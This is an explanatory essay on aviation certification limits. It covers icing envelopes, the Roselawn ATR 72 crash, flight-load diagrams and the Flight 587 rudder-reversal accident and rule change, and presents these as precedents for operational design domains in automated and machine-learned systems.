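# Certified Flight Envelopes and Icing Limits in Aviation as Precedents for Operational Design Domains

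## Certification, operating limits and the operational design domain

On October 31, 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184, an ATR 72 turboprop certified for flight in icing, crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people aboard. It had been flying through freezing drizzle with drops larger than its certification covered, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*.

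Every approval to fly comes with limits. These include the flight envelope, which is the combinations of speed, altitude and load in which an aircraft may fly, and the icing envelope, which is the range of icing conditions that a manufacturer must show its aircraft can handle. Engineers of automated and machine-learned systems now write similar limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), which describe the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The aviation limits are much older, and investigators have examined in detail what happened when one of them left out weather that aircraft encountered.

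### What a type certificate covers

Type certification is a regulator's finding that an aircraft design meets the airworthiness rules. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, set out the procedure. Any interested person may apply, but the applicant is nearly always the manufacturer. The applicant must run the inspections and tests, show that the design complies with each applicable rule, explain to the FAA how it showed this, and sign a statement of compliance. The FAA examines the evidence, can run its own tests, and decides whether the design meets the rules or makes up for any shortfall with an equivalent level of safety. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. For a foreign design, such as the French-built ATR 72, the FAA may act on a certification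 by the authorities of the country of design.

An aircraft must generally meet the rules in force on the date of application. If a design has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. An application for a transport aircraft lasts five years unless the FAA allows longer, and the FAA estimates that certifying a new type takes five to nine years. The first aircraft built may therefore be certified under rules, and assumptions about weather, that are already several years old.

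The FAA's *How it Works* (2026), a plain-language guide, divides the certification process into seven phases. The FAA and the applicant first agree on the certification basis, the exact set of rules for the design. The applicant then plans the test, analysis, inspection or simulation that will show compliance with each rule. Later, flight tests must prove that the aircraft operates safely "in all defined conditions", so the proof covers only the conditions that have been defined. The minimum flying the regulations require to establish reliability is about what a busy airliner does in a month: 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine.

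The certificate therefore establishes only that a design, built as drawn, meets a particular set of rules within stated limits. It does not guarantee safety in all weather. The regulations count those operating limitations as part of the certificate.

Crews find those limits in the Airplane Flight Manual, which the applicant must finish before the FAA issues the certificate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014), every aircraft must come with a manual, and the parts the regulator has approved must be kept separate from the rest. The manual must state, among other things, the kinds of operation allowed, the extremes of outside temperature and altitude, and the load factors for which the manufacturer has proven the structure (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). A separate rule, the eCFR's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*, forbids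 anyone to operate a civil aircraft without complying with the limitations in its approved manual.

### Supercooled water and ice on a wing

Icing limits need more explanation than a maximum speed. Small water drops can stay liquid well below 0 °C, or "supercooled", until something starts the first ice crystal, such as a suitable speck of dust or a knock against a solid surface. Nearly all aircraft icing happens in clouds of supercooled drops, according to the FAA's *Pilot Guide* (2015), which advises crews on flight in icing. The drops freeze to the wing when it hits them. The build-up is often greatest a little below 0 °C, where liquid water can be abundant. Below about −20 °C, most clouds consist entirely of ice particles, which tend to bounce off.

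Small drops in very cold air freeze almost as soon as they strike, trapping air and forming rime, a rough, milky, brittle ice. Larger drops in air closer to the freezing point freeze slowly into clear ice, which is denser and harder and can grow into horns on the front of the wing. The effect on airflow depends mostly on the ice's position, size, shape and roughness. A thin layer that forms within minutes can sharply change an aircraft's stability, its control, and the speed at which its wing stalls (stops producing enough lift). Wind-tunnel tests indicate that thin ice, if rough enough, can do more harm than a thicker, smoother coat.

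Two quantities describe an icing cloud. Liquid water content is the mass of liquid water in a given volume of cloud, usually in grams per cubic metre. Median volume diameter is the drop diameter at which half the water is in larger drops and half in smaller ones, measured in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). A typical cloud drop is about 20 microns across, a fifth of the thickness of a human hair. Supercooled large droplets ("large droplets" for short) are those above 50 microns. They include freezing drizzle, with drops up to 500 microns, and freezing rain, with drops that typically measure 2 millimetres.

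Ice builds up faster when the air holds more water, and it forms further back along the wing when the drops are larger. Air parts ahead of the wing and flows around it. Small drops mostly follow the air, so they hit only near the very front of the wing, while large drops have too much inertia to make the turn and hit further back. That matters because ice protection covers only part of the wing. The ATR 72 has rubber boots along the leading edge that inflate to crack the ice off. Designers typically decide how far back such protection should reach by calculating where 40-micron drops land.

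Clouds with the same water content can have very different drop sizes. Half a gram of water in a cubic metre makes about 120 million drops of 20 microns, or about 120 raindrops of 2 millimetres. The median drop size can also be misleading. If 60% of a cloud's water is in 20-micron drops and 40% is in 200-micron drizzle, the median volume diameter is still 20 microns, the same as in an ordinary cloud. Only about one drop in 1,500 is drizzle, because each drizzle drop holds as much water as a thousand of the small ones. The eCFR's *Appendix O to Part 25*, the current US icing envelope for freezing drizzle and freezing rain, accounts for this by including clouds with a median below 40 microns as well as above it, and by describing them by the whole spread of drop sizes.

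Large droplets form in two main ways. Freezing rain usually begins as snow that melts in a warm layer of air and then falls into a cold one, so a pilot who meets it can normally find warmer air by climbing. Freezing drizzle more often grows inside a cold cloud, where drops of about 30 microns begin to settle, collide with smaller drops and absorb them, so there may be no warmer air above. According to some studies the FAA cites, more than 80% of freezing drizzle aloft in non-convective clouds forms by collision.

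### Four regions that need not coincide

The ATR 72 was certified using Appendix C, the original icing envelope in the US rules for transport aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix C* (2022) defines the envelope's conditions for sustained icing by liquid water content, the "mean effective diameter" of the drops, air temperature, and the relationship among the three. Mean effective diameter is equivalent to median volume diameter under the instruments and assumptions of the period.

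Leave temperature aside and imagine a graph, with median volume diameter along the bottom and liquid water content up the side. Every icing cloud is then a point on it, and an aircraft type has four regions:

- Conditions tested: the points at which somebody tried the aircraft out. For the ATR 72 these included flights in natural icing and flights with artificial ice shapes fixed to the airframe.
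- Conditions approved: the area that the certificate covers. In layered clouds, Appendix C stops at a drop diameter of 40 microns.
- Conditions met in service: the clouds that crews actually fly through over the years.
- Conditions the aircraft would survive: the area in which it stays controllable, whatever its papers say.

Approval covers a continuous region of the graph, although only scattered points within it were tested. It therefore always relies on an inference that what held at those points also holds between them. This inference is usually good for a well-understood wing in small cloud drops.

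Most icing clouds that aircraft meet in service fall within the approved icing envelope, but some have larger drops or higher water contents. According to the FAA, Appendix C was meant to include 99% of icing encounters, which leaves one in a hundred outside. If encounters were independent, an aircraft that met icing a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of meeting conditions outside the envelope at least once. Encounters are not independent (a winter schedule around the Great Lakes differs from a summer one in Texas), so the figure is only an illustration, but a whole fleet flying for years will still meet such conditions.

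No one maps the full edge of the survivable region, because finding it in flight means crossing it. Before the Roselawn accident, the industry assumed that an aircraft designed to Appendix C had enough margin to fly without restriction in all icing. Service history has supported this assumption for most large transport aircraft, but it proved wrong for some aircraft that combine pneumatic boots with unpowered controls, which the pilot moves by muscle alone. Two aircraft types can therefore have the same approved region but survivable regions of quite different shapes. The drizzle that Flight 4184 encountered was outside both the approved and survivable regions for the ATR 72.

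There are other mismatches too. A manufacturer may have to show that its aircraft can safely leave icing conditions that the aircraft is not allowed to enter deliberately. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional operating limitations* prohibits intentional flight in large-droplet conditions for which an aircraft is not approved, and requires the crew to leave all icing conditions if they encounter such conditions anyway. Presumably, hardly any flights encounter some of the approved conditions.

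Clouds outside an aircraft's icing approval are most misleading when the aircraft survives them, because each uneventful flight looks like evidence that such flying is allowed. The FAA says one factor in the Roselawn accident was a mistaken belief among crews that an aircraft certified for icing could fly safely in all icing. Its *Pilot Guide* still warns pilots not to become complacent after their equipment has worked many times before.

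### The operational design domain and the learned component

The operational design domain (ODD) comes from road vehicles, where J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets the standard vocabulary. SAE issued the first version in January 2014, and the current one is its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). J3016, as quoted by ACT Research, a firm that follows the trucking industry, defines an ODD as the "specific conditions" in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is designed to function". J3016 sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 3 and 4 mean automated driving under defined conditions, and only Level 5 means driving wherever and whenever a human could. Below Level 5, a buyer therefore learns rather little from the claim that a car drives itself unless the maker also states the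 ODD.

A usable statement of an operational design domain (ODD) is fairly detailed. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) has published a vocabulary for writing one, which includes terms for weather, road surface, road infrastructure, other road users and connectivity. A shuttle's ODD might limit it to a fixed set of streets in daylight, and allow light rain but not snow.

J3016 is expressly not a safety standard, and no regulator makes a finding when a manufacturer applies its definition of an ODD, whereas a type certificate means that someone other than the maker has examined the aircraft's approved region. On the graph of four regions, an ODD alone marks the area the designers were aiming for. It doesn't specify how much of that area they tested, how often the vehicle will stray outside it, or what happens when it does. Aviation guidance has since adopted the term for machine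 learning, mostly in a narrower sense that applies to one part of an aircraft.

A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data. In conventional software, an engineer writes down what the program should do, and another engineer can check the code against that description. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) explain in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* that in machine learning, statistical algorithms infer the intended behaviour from data. Training typically adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples.

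Many different rules fit the same examples. If inputs of 0, 1 and 2 should give outputs of 0, 1 and 2, the rule y = x fits perfectly. So does y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added term is zero at all three points. The two rules stay close between the examples, giving 1.5 and 1.125 at x = 1.5, but at x = 5 they give 5 and 65. The examples don't favour either rule, and a test at 0, 1 and 2 would pass both.

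Real models take many inputs and can contain millions of adjustable numbers. Their designers favour methods that tend towards smooth, simple rules, which helps a good deal near the training examples but guarantees very little far from them. Kaakai and colleagues therefore hold that one can reasonably expect acceptable behaviour on new data inside the model's domain, and that the model should not process data from outside it. Keeping such data out requires a separate check, because a model trained on inputs from 0 to 2 will ordinarily accept a 5 and return a number in the usual format without warning.

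## How limits on speed and structural load are set

The structural part of the flight envelope is a graph of load factor against airspeed. Load factor is lift divided by weight, measured in g. It is 1 g in steady level flight and 2 g in a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. The rule that defines the graph appears beside the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* (2012). It requires the manufacturer to meet the strength requirements at every combination of speed and load factor on or inside the graph's boundary. The aircraft's structural operating limits come from the same graph. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own code for large aircraft, CS-25, which shares the section numbers and most of the wording of the US rules in Part 25.

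### The speed and load diagram

The stall sets the curved left-hand boundary. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a slow wing stalls before it can produce much load. A wing that can barely support an aircraft at 120 knots (nautical miles per hour) can produce about 2 g at 170 knots and 4 g at 240 knots.

The top of the diagram is a flat line at the positive limit load factor, the largest that designers expect from manoeuvres in service. Section 25.337 sets it at 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000), where W is the maximum take-off weight in pounds, with a minimum of 2.5 g and a maximum of 3.8 g. For any aircraft above 50,000 pounds, the limit is therefore 2.5 g. The bottom line is at −1 g, where the wings push down as hard as they normally lift. It stays there up to the design cruising speed, then rises to zero at the design dive speed, which is the right edge of the diagram.

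Gusts load an aircraft without any action by the pilot. When an aircraft flying at speed V meets an upward gust of speed U, the oncoming air tilts by an angle of roughly U/V. The extra lift is proportional to that angle and to V², and therefore to U × V. The same gust adds twice the load at twice the speed, so gust cases on the traditional diagram are straight lines fanning out from 1 g.

Section 25.341 defines each gust as having a smooth profile and requires the manufacturer to consider a range of gust lengths, because a flexible airframe responds more strongly to some lengths than to others. The reference gust at sea level is 56 feet per second at cruising speed and half that at dive speed, since a crew is unlikely to meet the worst gust while also flying far too fast.

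### Manoeuvring speed

The stall curve meets the 2.5 g line at a speed that matters a good deal for what follows. At the stall speed V_S, the most lift the wing can produce just equals the weight. At any other speed V, the most it can produce is (V/V_S)² times the weight. Setting that ratio equal to the limit load factor n gives the manoeuvring speed:

V_A = V_S × √n

With a stall speed of 120 knots and a limit of 2.5 g, V_A is 120 × 1.58, or about 190 knots. Below that speed, a pilot who pulls back too hard stalls the wing before the load reaches 2.5 g. Above it, the wing can produce enough lift to overload the structure.

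Manoeuvring speed falls as the aircraft burns fuel. At 80% of the original weight, the stall speed in this example is 107 knots and V_A is 170 knots. The wing produces as much lift as before at any given speed, but it accelerates the lighter aircraft harder, which increases the load on engine mounts and everything else fixed to the airframe.

The eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* sets V_S × √n as the minimum design manoeuvring speed, so a manufacturer may choose a higher one, at which the wing might not stall before the load exceeds its limit. The eCFR's *§ 25.1507 Maneuvering speed* forbids an operating manoeuvring speed above the design one. The derivation of V_S × √n covers only the wing and a single pull on the controls, not the tail fin or a second input that a pilot makes while the aircraft is still responding to the first.

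### What the margins absorb

The same imaginary aircraft might have these speeds:

| Speed | Knots | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Stall speed, V_S | 120 | Slowest steady level flight |
| Manoeuvring speed, V_A | 190 | Stall curve meets the 2.5 g limit |
| Maximum operating speed, V_MO | 320 | Crews may not deliberately exceed it |
| Design cruising speed, V_C | 320 | Highest speed for the full reference gust |
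| Design dive speed, V_D | 400 | Right-hand edge of the diagram |
| Flutter clearance | 460 | Analysis must show no flutter up to here |

A separate margin applies to structural strength. The structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and ultimate load, which is 1.5 times as large, for three seconds without failing. For a limit of 2.5 g, the ultimate load is 3.75 g. An FAA engineer said at a public hearing on the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 that an aircraft should experience limit load once in its lifetime and ultimate load never (US National Transportation Safety Board accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer*, 2004).

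The factor of 1.5 has to cover rare loads above the forecast, variation in materials and workmanship, and calculation errors. It works well when designers have identified the right load case but somewhat underestimated the load, and is much less reliable when they have missed a case, because they have no load to multiply for that case. It also isn't obvious what an engineer would multiply by 1.5 in a learned component.

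In the eCFR text, the cruising speed must exceed the design speed for the strongest gusts by at least 1.32 times the reference gust speed, about 44 knots at sea level, to allow for accidental gains in speed in severe turbulence. The gap between cruising and dive speed allows for an upset. The manufacturer can keep the cruising speed at or below 80% of the dive speed, as in the table. Otherwise it must calculate how much speed the aircraft gains if an upset leaves it flying 7.5 degrees below its original path for 20 seconds before the pilot pulls up at 1.5 g. At a true airspeed of 450 knots, the aircraft would drop about 600 metres before the recovery starts. The gap must also allow for jet streams, cold fronts, instrument errors and differences between airframes.

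Section 25.1505 requires the maximum operating speed to be no higher than the design cruising speed, and far enough below the dive speed that a crew is very unlikely to reach dive speed by accident.

Flutter needs a separate margin because extra strength may not prevent it. It is a vibration in which the airflow feeds energy into the bending and twisting of a wing or tail faster than the structure can dissipate it, and it can destroy an aircraft in seconds. Section 25.629 requires the manufacturer to show freedom from flutter up to 15% beyond the dive speed. This margin covers errors in the estimates of stiffness, mass and airflow used in the calculation.

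### Approaching a limit in flight

Analysis covers the last 15%, so nobody has to fly the hypothetical aircraft at 460 knots. Flight tests check the analysis up to a demonstrated dive speed.

The team begins at a moderate speed, where it expects vibrations to die away quickly. At each test speed, the pilot taps the controls or a device on the airframe shakes the structure, and engineers measure the damping, the rate at which the vibration fades. They compare the result with the prediction before allowing the next increase. Suppose damping is 6% at 340 knots, 5.5% at 360 and 5% at 380. A straight line through those points gives 4.5% at 400, so the next step looks safe. If the reading at 380 were 3%, they would stop and find out why. The rule requires a proper margin of damping up to the demonstrated dive speed, with no large and rapid drop as the aircraft approaches that speed.

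Strength testing also relies on calculation for the most extreme loads. Engineers measure loads in flight during milder manoeuvres, correct their model to match, and use it to calculate the extreme loads. A ground rig then applies those loads to a real structure. Since 1970 the US rules have required manufacturers to measure loads in flight unless they show that their methods for determining loads are reliable. Regulators let Airbus use the 1965 version of the rule, which did not include this requirement, for the A300-600, the type involved in the Flight 587 accident. Airbus did check its load model against ground and flight tests.

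A cautious build-up of this kind can only reveal problems that occur in the conditions tested along the way. An FAA test pilot told the NTSB's hearing that pilots carry out the agency's sideslip tests in "a very slow, methodical way", pressing the rudder pedal gently until the aircraft flies steadily at an angle to its direction of travel. Such tests can reach a large angle without showing what happens when a pilot stamps on one pedal and then the other.

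The flight manual lists the results as limitations, giving the crew a speed but not the manoeuvre that the engineers assumed in calculating it. At the time of the accident, US rules required manufacturers to give pilots the manoeuvring speed and to state that they should use full rudder and ailerons (the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft) only below it. Many pilots understandably took this to mean that they could move the controls however they liked below that speed.

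### American Airlines Flight 587

On the morning of November 12, 2001, Flight 587 took off from New York's Kennedy airport for Santo Domingo, about 100 seconds behind a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747. It flew into the 747's wake twice, the second time at about 240 knots. The first officer, who was flying, then turned the control wheel and pushed the right rudder pedal, then the left, then the right again. The NTSB counted five cyclic pedal movements in about seven seconds. The tail fin then broke off, and the aircraft crashed into Belle Harbor, a residential area of Queens, killing all 260 people aboard and five on the ground.

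The wake was unremarkable. In the NTSB's simulation, the wake alone would have banked the aircraft another 10 degrees and produced a sideslip (the angle between where the aircraft points and where it is going) of less than 2.5 degrees. With the pilot's inputs, the sideslip reached 10 to 12.5 degrees.

The NTSB compared the bending load at the root of the fin with the design values, in newton-metres:

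- Limit load: 0.86 million.
- Ultimate load: 1.29 million.
- Load at which a nearly identical fin broke in Airbus's 1986 ground test: 1.68 million.
- Estimated load on Flight 587 when the fin broke: 1.58 to 1.84 million, or 1.83 to 2.14 times the limit.

The fin was therefore stronger than the rules required, and it failed at about the load predicted from the ground test. Investigators found no fatigue or earlier damage that could explain the break. Designers had sized the fin's rear fittings, where the failure began, for the sideways gust case, which bent the fin more than any rudder manoeuvre in the rules.

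The rudder rule required the designer to consider a single rudder input, in which the pilot suddenly applies full rudder, the aircraft swings out and settles at a steady sideslip, and the pilot then returns the rudder to neutral. At the furthest point of the first swing, the load from the rudder opposes the load from the sideslip. If the pilot reverses the rudder at that moment, the two loads add together.

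Each rudder reversal also makes the next swing larger. Witnesses at the hearing put the first swing at 1.5 to 1.6 times the steady sideslip from full rudder. If the steady sideslip is 1 unit and the first swing reaches 1.5, a reversal at that peak moves the resting point to 1 unit on the other side, which is 2.5 units away. If the aircraft again overshoots by half the distance, it reaches 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 units. The second reversal takes it to about 2.6 and the third to 2.8, and further reversals would never take it past 3. This calculation is simplified, because airflow starts to separate from a real fin at large angles, but it shows how a sequence of inputs can have a far larger effect than any one of them.

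All of this happened below the manoeuvring speed (V_A). American's operating manual mentioned that speed only once, giving it as 270 knots and labelling it the speed for flying through turbulence. The Airbus flight manual contained the official statement about full control inputs, but line pilots did not receive that manual. An Airbus vice president testified that V_A was a design speed, not an operational one. However, the airline's managing director of flight operations technical said most of its pilots believed they could safely apply right, left and right rudder below this speed. The FAA's own handbook for pilots had encouraged that belief by stating that below manoeuvring speed "any combination of flight control usage", including full deflection, should not overload the aircraft.

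Pilots also misunderstood the rudder limiter, a device that reduces how far the rudder can move as speed increases. On the A300-600, it cut the maximum deflection from 30 degrees at low speed to 9.3 degrees at 250 knots. American's A300 fleet standards manager testified that most pilots assumed such a device would protect the structure. The limiter could protect the structure against a single full rudder input, which is the case the certification rule covered.

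### Who was to blame

The limiter worked by shortening pedal travel. At 135 knots, full rudder took 4 inches of pedal travel and 65 pounds of force. At 250 knots, it took 1.2 inches and 32 pounds, of which the first 22 were needed to start the pedal moving. On the earlier A300B2 and B4, full rudder at 250 knots still took 4 inches and 125 pounds. In degrees of rudder per pound beyond the starting force, the newer pedals were about ten times as sensitive. Among the types for which the NTSB had figures, only the closely related A310 matched them. No certification rule limited pedal sensitivity.

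Airbus and American had disagreed for some time (AIN, 2007), partly over whether the pilot or a fault had moved the rudder. The NTSB largely settled that question with ground tests on another A300-600, in which only a pilot pressing the pedals reproduced the pattern on the flight recorder.

American's training was harder to assess. Airbus, Boeing and the FAA had all written to the airline before the accident with concerns about how it taught pilots to use the rudder when recovering from upsets, according to *American Airlines Flight 587, A300-B4, In-Flight Break-up, New York, November 2001*, an account by the RVS research group in Bielefeld, Germany. American replied that it did not teach the technique they described. The manufacturers also objected to the use of simulators for this training, because a simulator is reliable only where flight data support it, and airlines were developing techniques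 for attitudes for which nobody had supplied data.

The service record partly supports the case against the pedals. Up to February 2004, the A300-600 and A310 had six events between them in which a pilot used the rudder and the fin exceeded its limit load, in about 16 million flight hours. The A300B2 and B4 had none in nearly 10 million. Six is a small number, though, and the Airbus A320, with equally short pedal travel, had none in 33 million hours, although its electronic flight controls make the comparison inexact. Airbus based its argument on the force the first officer used, which it calculated at up to 140 pounds when about 30 would have moved the pedal to its stop. A force of 140 pounds would also have been enough for full rudder on the older A300, but he would have had to move the pedals over three times as far each way, which is difficult to do quickly. The FAA (2011) cited a later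 study that identified short pedal travel as the key factor in excessive pedal use.

The NTSB named the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" inputs in its statement of probable cause, and listed the rudder system and American's training as contributing factors. Learmount reported in *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective* that board member Carol Carmody objected to what she saw as an attempt to play down the training. The board's chairman complained publicly about lobbying, according to RVS. The finding seems fair on the evidence, but the first officer's inputs are an incomplete explanation because his employer, his handbook and the controls gave him so little reason to expect the result.

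There had been warnings in two earlier incidents, both of which loaded the fin beyond ultimate load. In 1991 an A310 of the German airline Interflug stalled repeatedly during an abandoned landing at Moscow, and its pilot's alternating rudder inputs loaded the fin to 1.55 times the limit. In 1997 American Flight 903, another A300-600, stalled near West Palm Beach, and the load on its fin reached at least 1.53 times the limit. Airbus noted in an internal memorandum weeks after the second incident that the fin might have reached ultimate load, but American's inspections found no damage. A more thorough inspection in March 2002 found that layers of composite had separated at one of the rear fittings. The FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) acknowledges that both aircraft survived only because their fins were stronger than the rules required.

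### New wording, then a new rule

The FAA has since changed section 25.1583 to require manufacturers to warn pilots that large, rapid control reversals may break the structure at any speed, including below V_A. An industry training guide, revised in 2004, added that rudder limiters do not protect against such reversals.

These changes didn't reach every pilot. An FAA-sponsored international survey in 2006 found that pilots used the rudder more than experts had thought, and that many didn't know, even after specific training, that they should not reverse it. In 2008 the crew of Air Canada Flight 190 reversed the rudder four times over Washington state and exceeded the fin's limit load by 29%.

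The FAA concluded that training could not solve the problem, so it changed the load case. Under section 25.353, the designer must assume that a pilot applies full rudder, fully reverses it three times, each time at the furthest point of the aircraft's swing, and then returns it to neutral. The requirement covers speeds up to the design cruising speed. Manufacturers' data showed that sideslip grows little after the third reversal, which roughly matches the arithmetic above. Because such sequences are rare, the rule treats the resulting load as the ultimate load and does not multiply it by the 1.5 safety factor.

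Airbus and the business-jet maker Textron Aviation asked for a single rudder reversal instead of three. They argued that Flight 587 was a unique case, that designing for three reversals might make aircraft heavier, and that better training would achieve more. The FAA pointed to the survey and to the incidents that had happened despite training. It also expected most manufacturers to comply through flight-control software, at a cost of about $1.07 million across four new models in ten years. Airbus also asked to be allowed to comply by fitting a monitor that would warn pilots of improper rudder use. The FAA refused, because reversals tend to happen when pilots are startled and busy, and a warning would work only if they reacted correctly.

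EASA acted before the FAA, imposing special conditions on new designs from 2016, according to AIN (2018), and adding a permanent rule to CS-25 in November 2018. The European rule covers all large aircraft, while the American rule excludes those whose rudders are moved only by the pilot's effort. The FAA had found no full-pedal reversals on such aircraft and judged the cost of including them too high.

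The older rule on single pedal inputs, *§ 25.351 Yaw maneuver conditions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, remains in force and now extends to the dive speed. *AC 25.353-1*, the FAA's guidance for applicants, explains that the agency intends this rule and the reversal rule together to cover every manoeuvre load it expects pedal inputs to cause in flight. The reversal rule took effect on January 23, 2023, more than 21 years after the accident. It applies to new type certificates, and to a modified version of an older design only if the FAA's rules for changed aircraft require it.

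## How the icing envelope was drawn and how aircraft are tested against it

The people who drew the icing envelope had to sample clouds because they couldn't calculate the weather along an air route the way an engineer can calculate the load on a fin once a rule specifies the rudder movement. They did most of this work in a few winters in the 1940s, and regulators have barely changed the main curves since.

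### Weighing ice in the air

The icing envelope grew out of work on heated wings. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, had found that a wing stayed free of ice if its heaters could warm the front tenth by 100 °F (56 °C) in dry air. Wartime designers used this rule of thumb, but they needed to know how much water clouds hold and how large the drops are to calculate how much heat a wing needed. In 1944 NACA and the Army began flights to measure both. William Lewis, who helped draw up the envelope, later described the work at a symposium whose papers appear in the FAA's *Aircraft Ice Protection* (1969).

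The main instrument was a set of four rotating cylinders of different diameters. The crew exposed it to the airstream for a measured time, took it apart, and weighed the ice from each cylinder. Small drops follow the air around a thick cylinder, as they do around a wing, but hit a thin one, which barely disturbs the air. A larger share of ice on the thick cylinders therefore indicates larger drops, and the total weight of ice indicates the liquid water content.

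Each reading was an average over several miles of cloud and gave only a rough idea of how widely the drop sizes varied. Lewis thought that about half the water in a typical cloud is in drops between 80% and 130% of the effective diameter, or 16 to 26 microns when that diameter is 20 microns. The cylinders were also unreliable just below freezing, because some of the water ran off before it froze.

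The Air Force flew over the upper Mississippi Valley, and NACA over the Great Lakes and the western states. By 1948 they had about 1,000 measurements from 240 icing encounters, 167 in layered cloud and 73 in cumulus. Lewis and a colleague turned these into a table of recommended design conditions. NACA published it in March 1949 to meet an immediate need and expected to revise it as more data came in. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, then the regulator, adopted the two main envelopes for certification, and they have been in the rules as Appendix C since 1964.

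Estimates of the maximum liquid water content fell quickly between 1946 and 1949. According to icinganalysis' *Conclusions of the Meteorology of Icing Clouds Thread*, a review of the NACA papers by the engineer Donald Cook, a 1946 proposal gave a maximum of 3 grams per cubic metre. For the same conditions, a 1947 paper gave 1.5 and the 1949 table gave 0.8. The rules still use the 0.8 figure.

### Why large droplets are missing

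The FAA attributes the omission to how little researchers knew about large droplets when they collected the data. That was certainly true of freezing drizzle. At the 1969 symposium, Lewis briefly described how it forms, then added, "Without data, no more can be said." As late as 1983, an FAA-sponsored report found measurements of freezing rain and drizzle "essentially absent" from the icing database, according to the NTSB's report on Flight 4184, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996).

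The 1949 table did include freezing rain. The recommended conditions were drops of 1 millimetre, 0.15 grams of water per cubic metre, and temperatures from about −4 to 0 °C, across a distance of 100 miles. NACA had to calculate these values from an assumed rate of rainfall, because on the only flight where measurement was attempted, there was too little freezing rain to detect against the cloud it was falling through. Regulators left freezing rain out of Appendix C, and icinganalysis suggests they assumed that equipment designed for the other classes would be adequate.

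NACA also had data on larger cloud drops, which the envelope does not reflect. A 1952 analysis sorted the measurements by region, and the NTSB compared it with the rules. At a probability of one in a thousand, the largest effective drop diameter in layered cloud was 46 microns in the eastern United States and 78 microns on the Pacific coast, where clouds also held about three times as much water. The Appendix C envelope for layered cloud roughly matches the eastern figures. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because each maximum diameter is the end point of a statistical curve, where the water content has fallen to zero.

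The envelope's purpose probably shaped it as much as the data did. Jeck (2002), in *Icing Design Envelopes (14 CFR Parts 25 and 29, Appendix C)*, a guide to the curves from the FAA's research centre, notes that the layered-cloud conditions were those considered important for heated ice protection on large aircraft. The heat such a system needs depends mainly on how much water reaches the surface. A thin cloud of large drops brings little water, so a designer of heated wings could reasonably treat it as a minor case, even though it can put ice behind a rubber de-icing boot.

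There were hints of this at the time. NACA's C-46 research aircraft collected severe ice on its windshield in a cloud with only 0.15 grams of water per cubic metre but an unusually large median drop diameter of 50 microns. In 1947 Lewis advised designers to consider drops above 35 microns, though at low water content. According to another speaker at the FAA symposium, NACA's icing subcommittee dissolved itself ten years later after agreeing that no major areas of icing research remained.

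### Reading the curves

Appendix C has one envelope for layered clouds, which are wide and shallow, and another for cumulus, which is narrow and tall. It calls them continuous maximum and intermittent maximum icing. By convention, manufacturers use the first for the airframe and the second for the engines. These are some of the maximum water contents that Jeck reads from the curves, in grams per cubic metre:

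| Drop diameter (microns) | Continuous, 0 °C | Continuous, −20 °C | Intermittent, 0 °C | Intermittent, −20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.90 | 1.93 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 2.50 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The table ends at the same drop size as the continuous envelope, but the intermittent envelope extends to 50 microns. Lewis had found that drop size was only weakly related to water content or temperature, and he stressed that the curves do not describe a physical law. The permitted water content falls as the drops get larger because large drops are rare, and designing for large drops together with unusually high water content would mean preparing for two rare events at once.

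Each value is an average over a standard distance, which is 17.4 nautical miles (20 statute miles) for continuous icing and 2.6 nautical miles (3 statute miles) for intermittent icing. Jeck calls the distances arbitrary. They suited the NACA researchers because most of their readings were averages over roughly 10 and 3 miles.

For any distance other than the standard one, the designer multiplies the limit by a factor from a separate curve. In layered cloud at −10 °C with 20-micron drops, the limit over the standard distance is 0.415 grams of water per cubic metre. The factor is 0.46 over 100 nautical miles, which lowers the limit to 0.19, and 1.34 over 5 nautical miles, which raises it to 0.56. An aircraft flying the 100 miles still meets more than two and a half times as much water in total as one flying the standard distance.

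Engineers often overlook the distance when they plot their tests. Jeck gives a real example of seven exposures in an icing tunnel, all at −10 °C, 20 microns and 0.45 grams per cubic metre, but lasting from 3 to 25 minutes. On the standard graph, all seven appear as the same point, just above the limit. At 174 knots, the shortest test covered less than 9 nautical miles, where the limit is about 0.5 grams per cubic metre, so it was inside the envelope. The longest covered 72 nautical miles, where the limit is about 0.24, so it was nearly twice as severe as the envelope requires.

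The takeoff case uses fixed values instead of curves. It has one liquid water content (0.35 grams per cubic metre), one droplet diameter (20 microns) and one temperature (−9 °C), and it applies from the ground to 1,500 feet above the runway. The FAA added it in its 2007 rule, *Airplane Performance and Handling Qualities in Icing Conditions*.

### What a median diameter leaves out

All these values describe a cloud by a single drop diameter, so a cloud containing drizzle can appear ordinary. Even a little drizzle puts many large drops in an aircraft's path. Suppose a cloud holds 0.3 grams of water per cubic metre, a tenth of it in 200-micron drops and the rest in 20-micron drops. An aircraft flying at 175 knots travels through 90 metres of cloud a second, so each square centimetre of its frontal area has about 64 of the large drops in its path every second. A rotating cylinder would probably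 record this cloud as having only slightly larger drops than usual.

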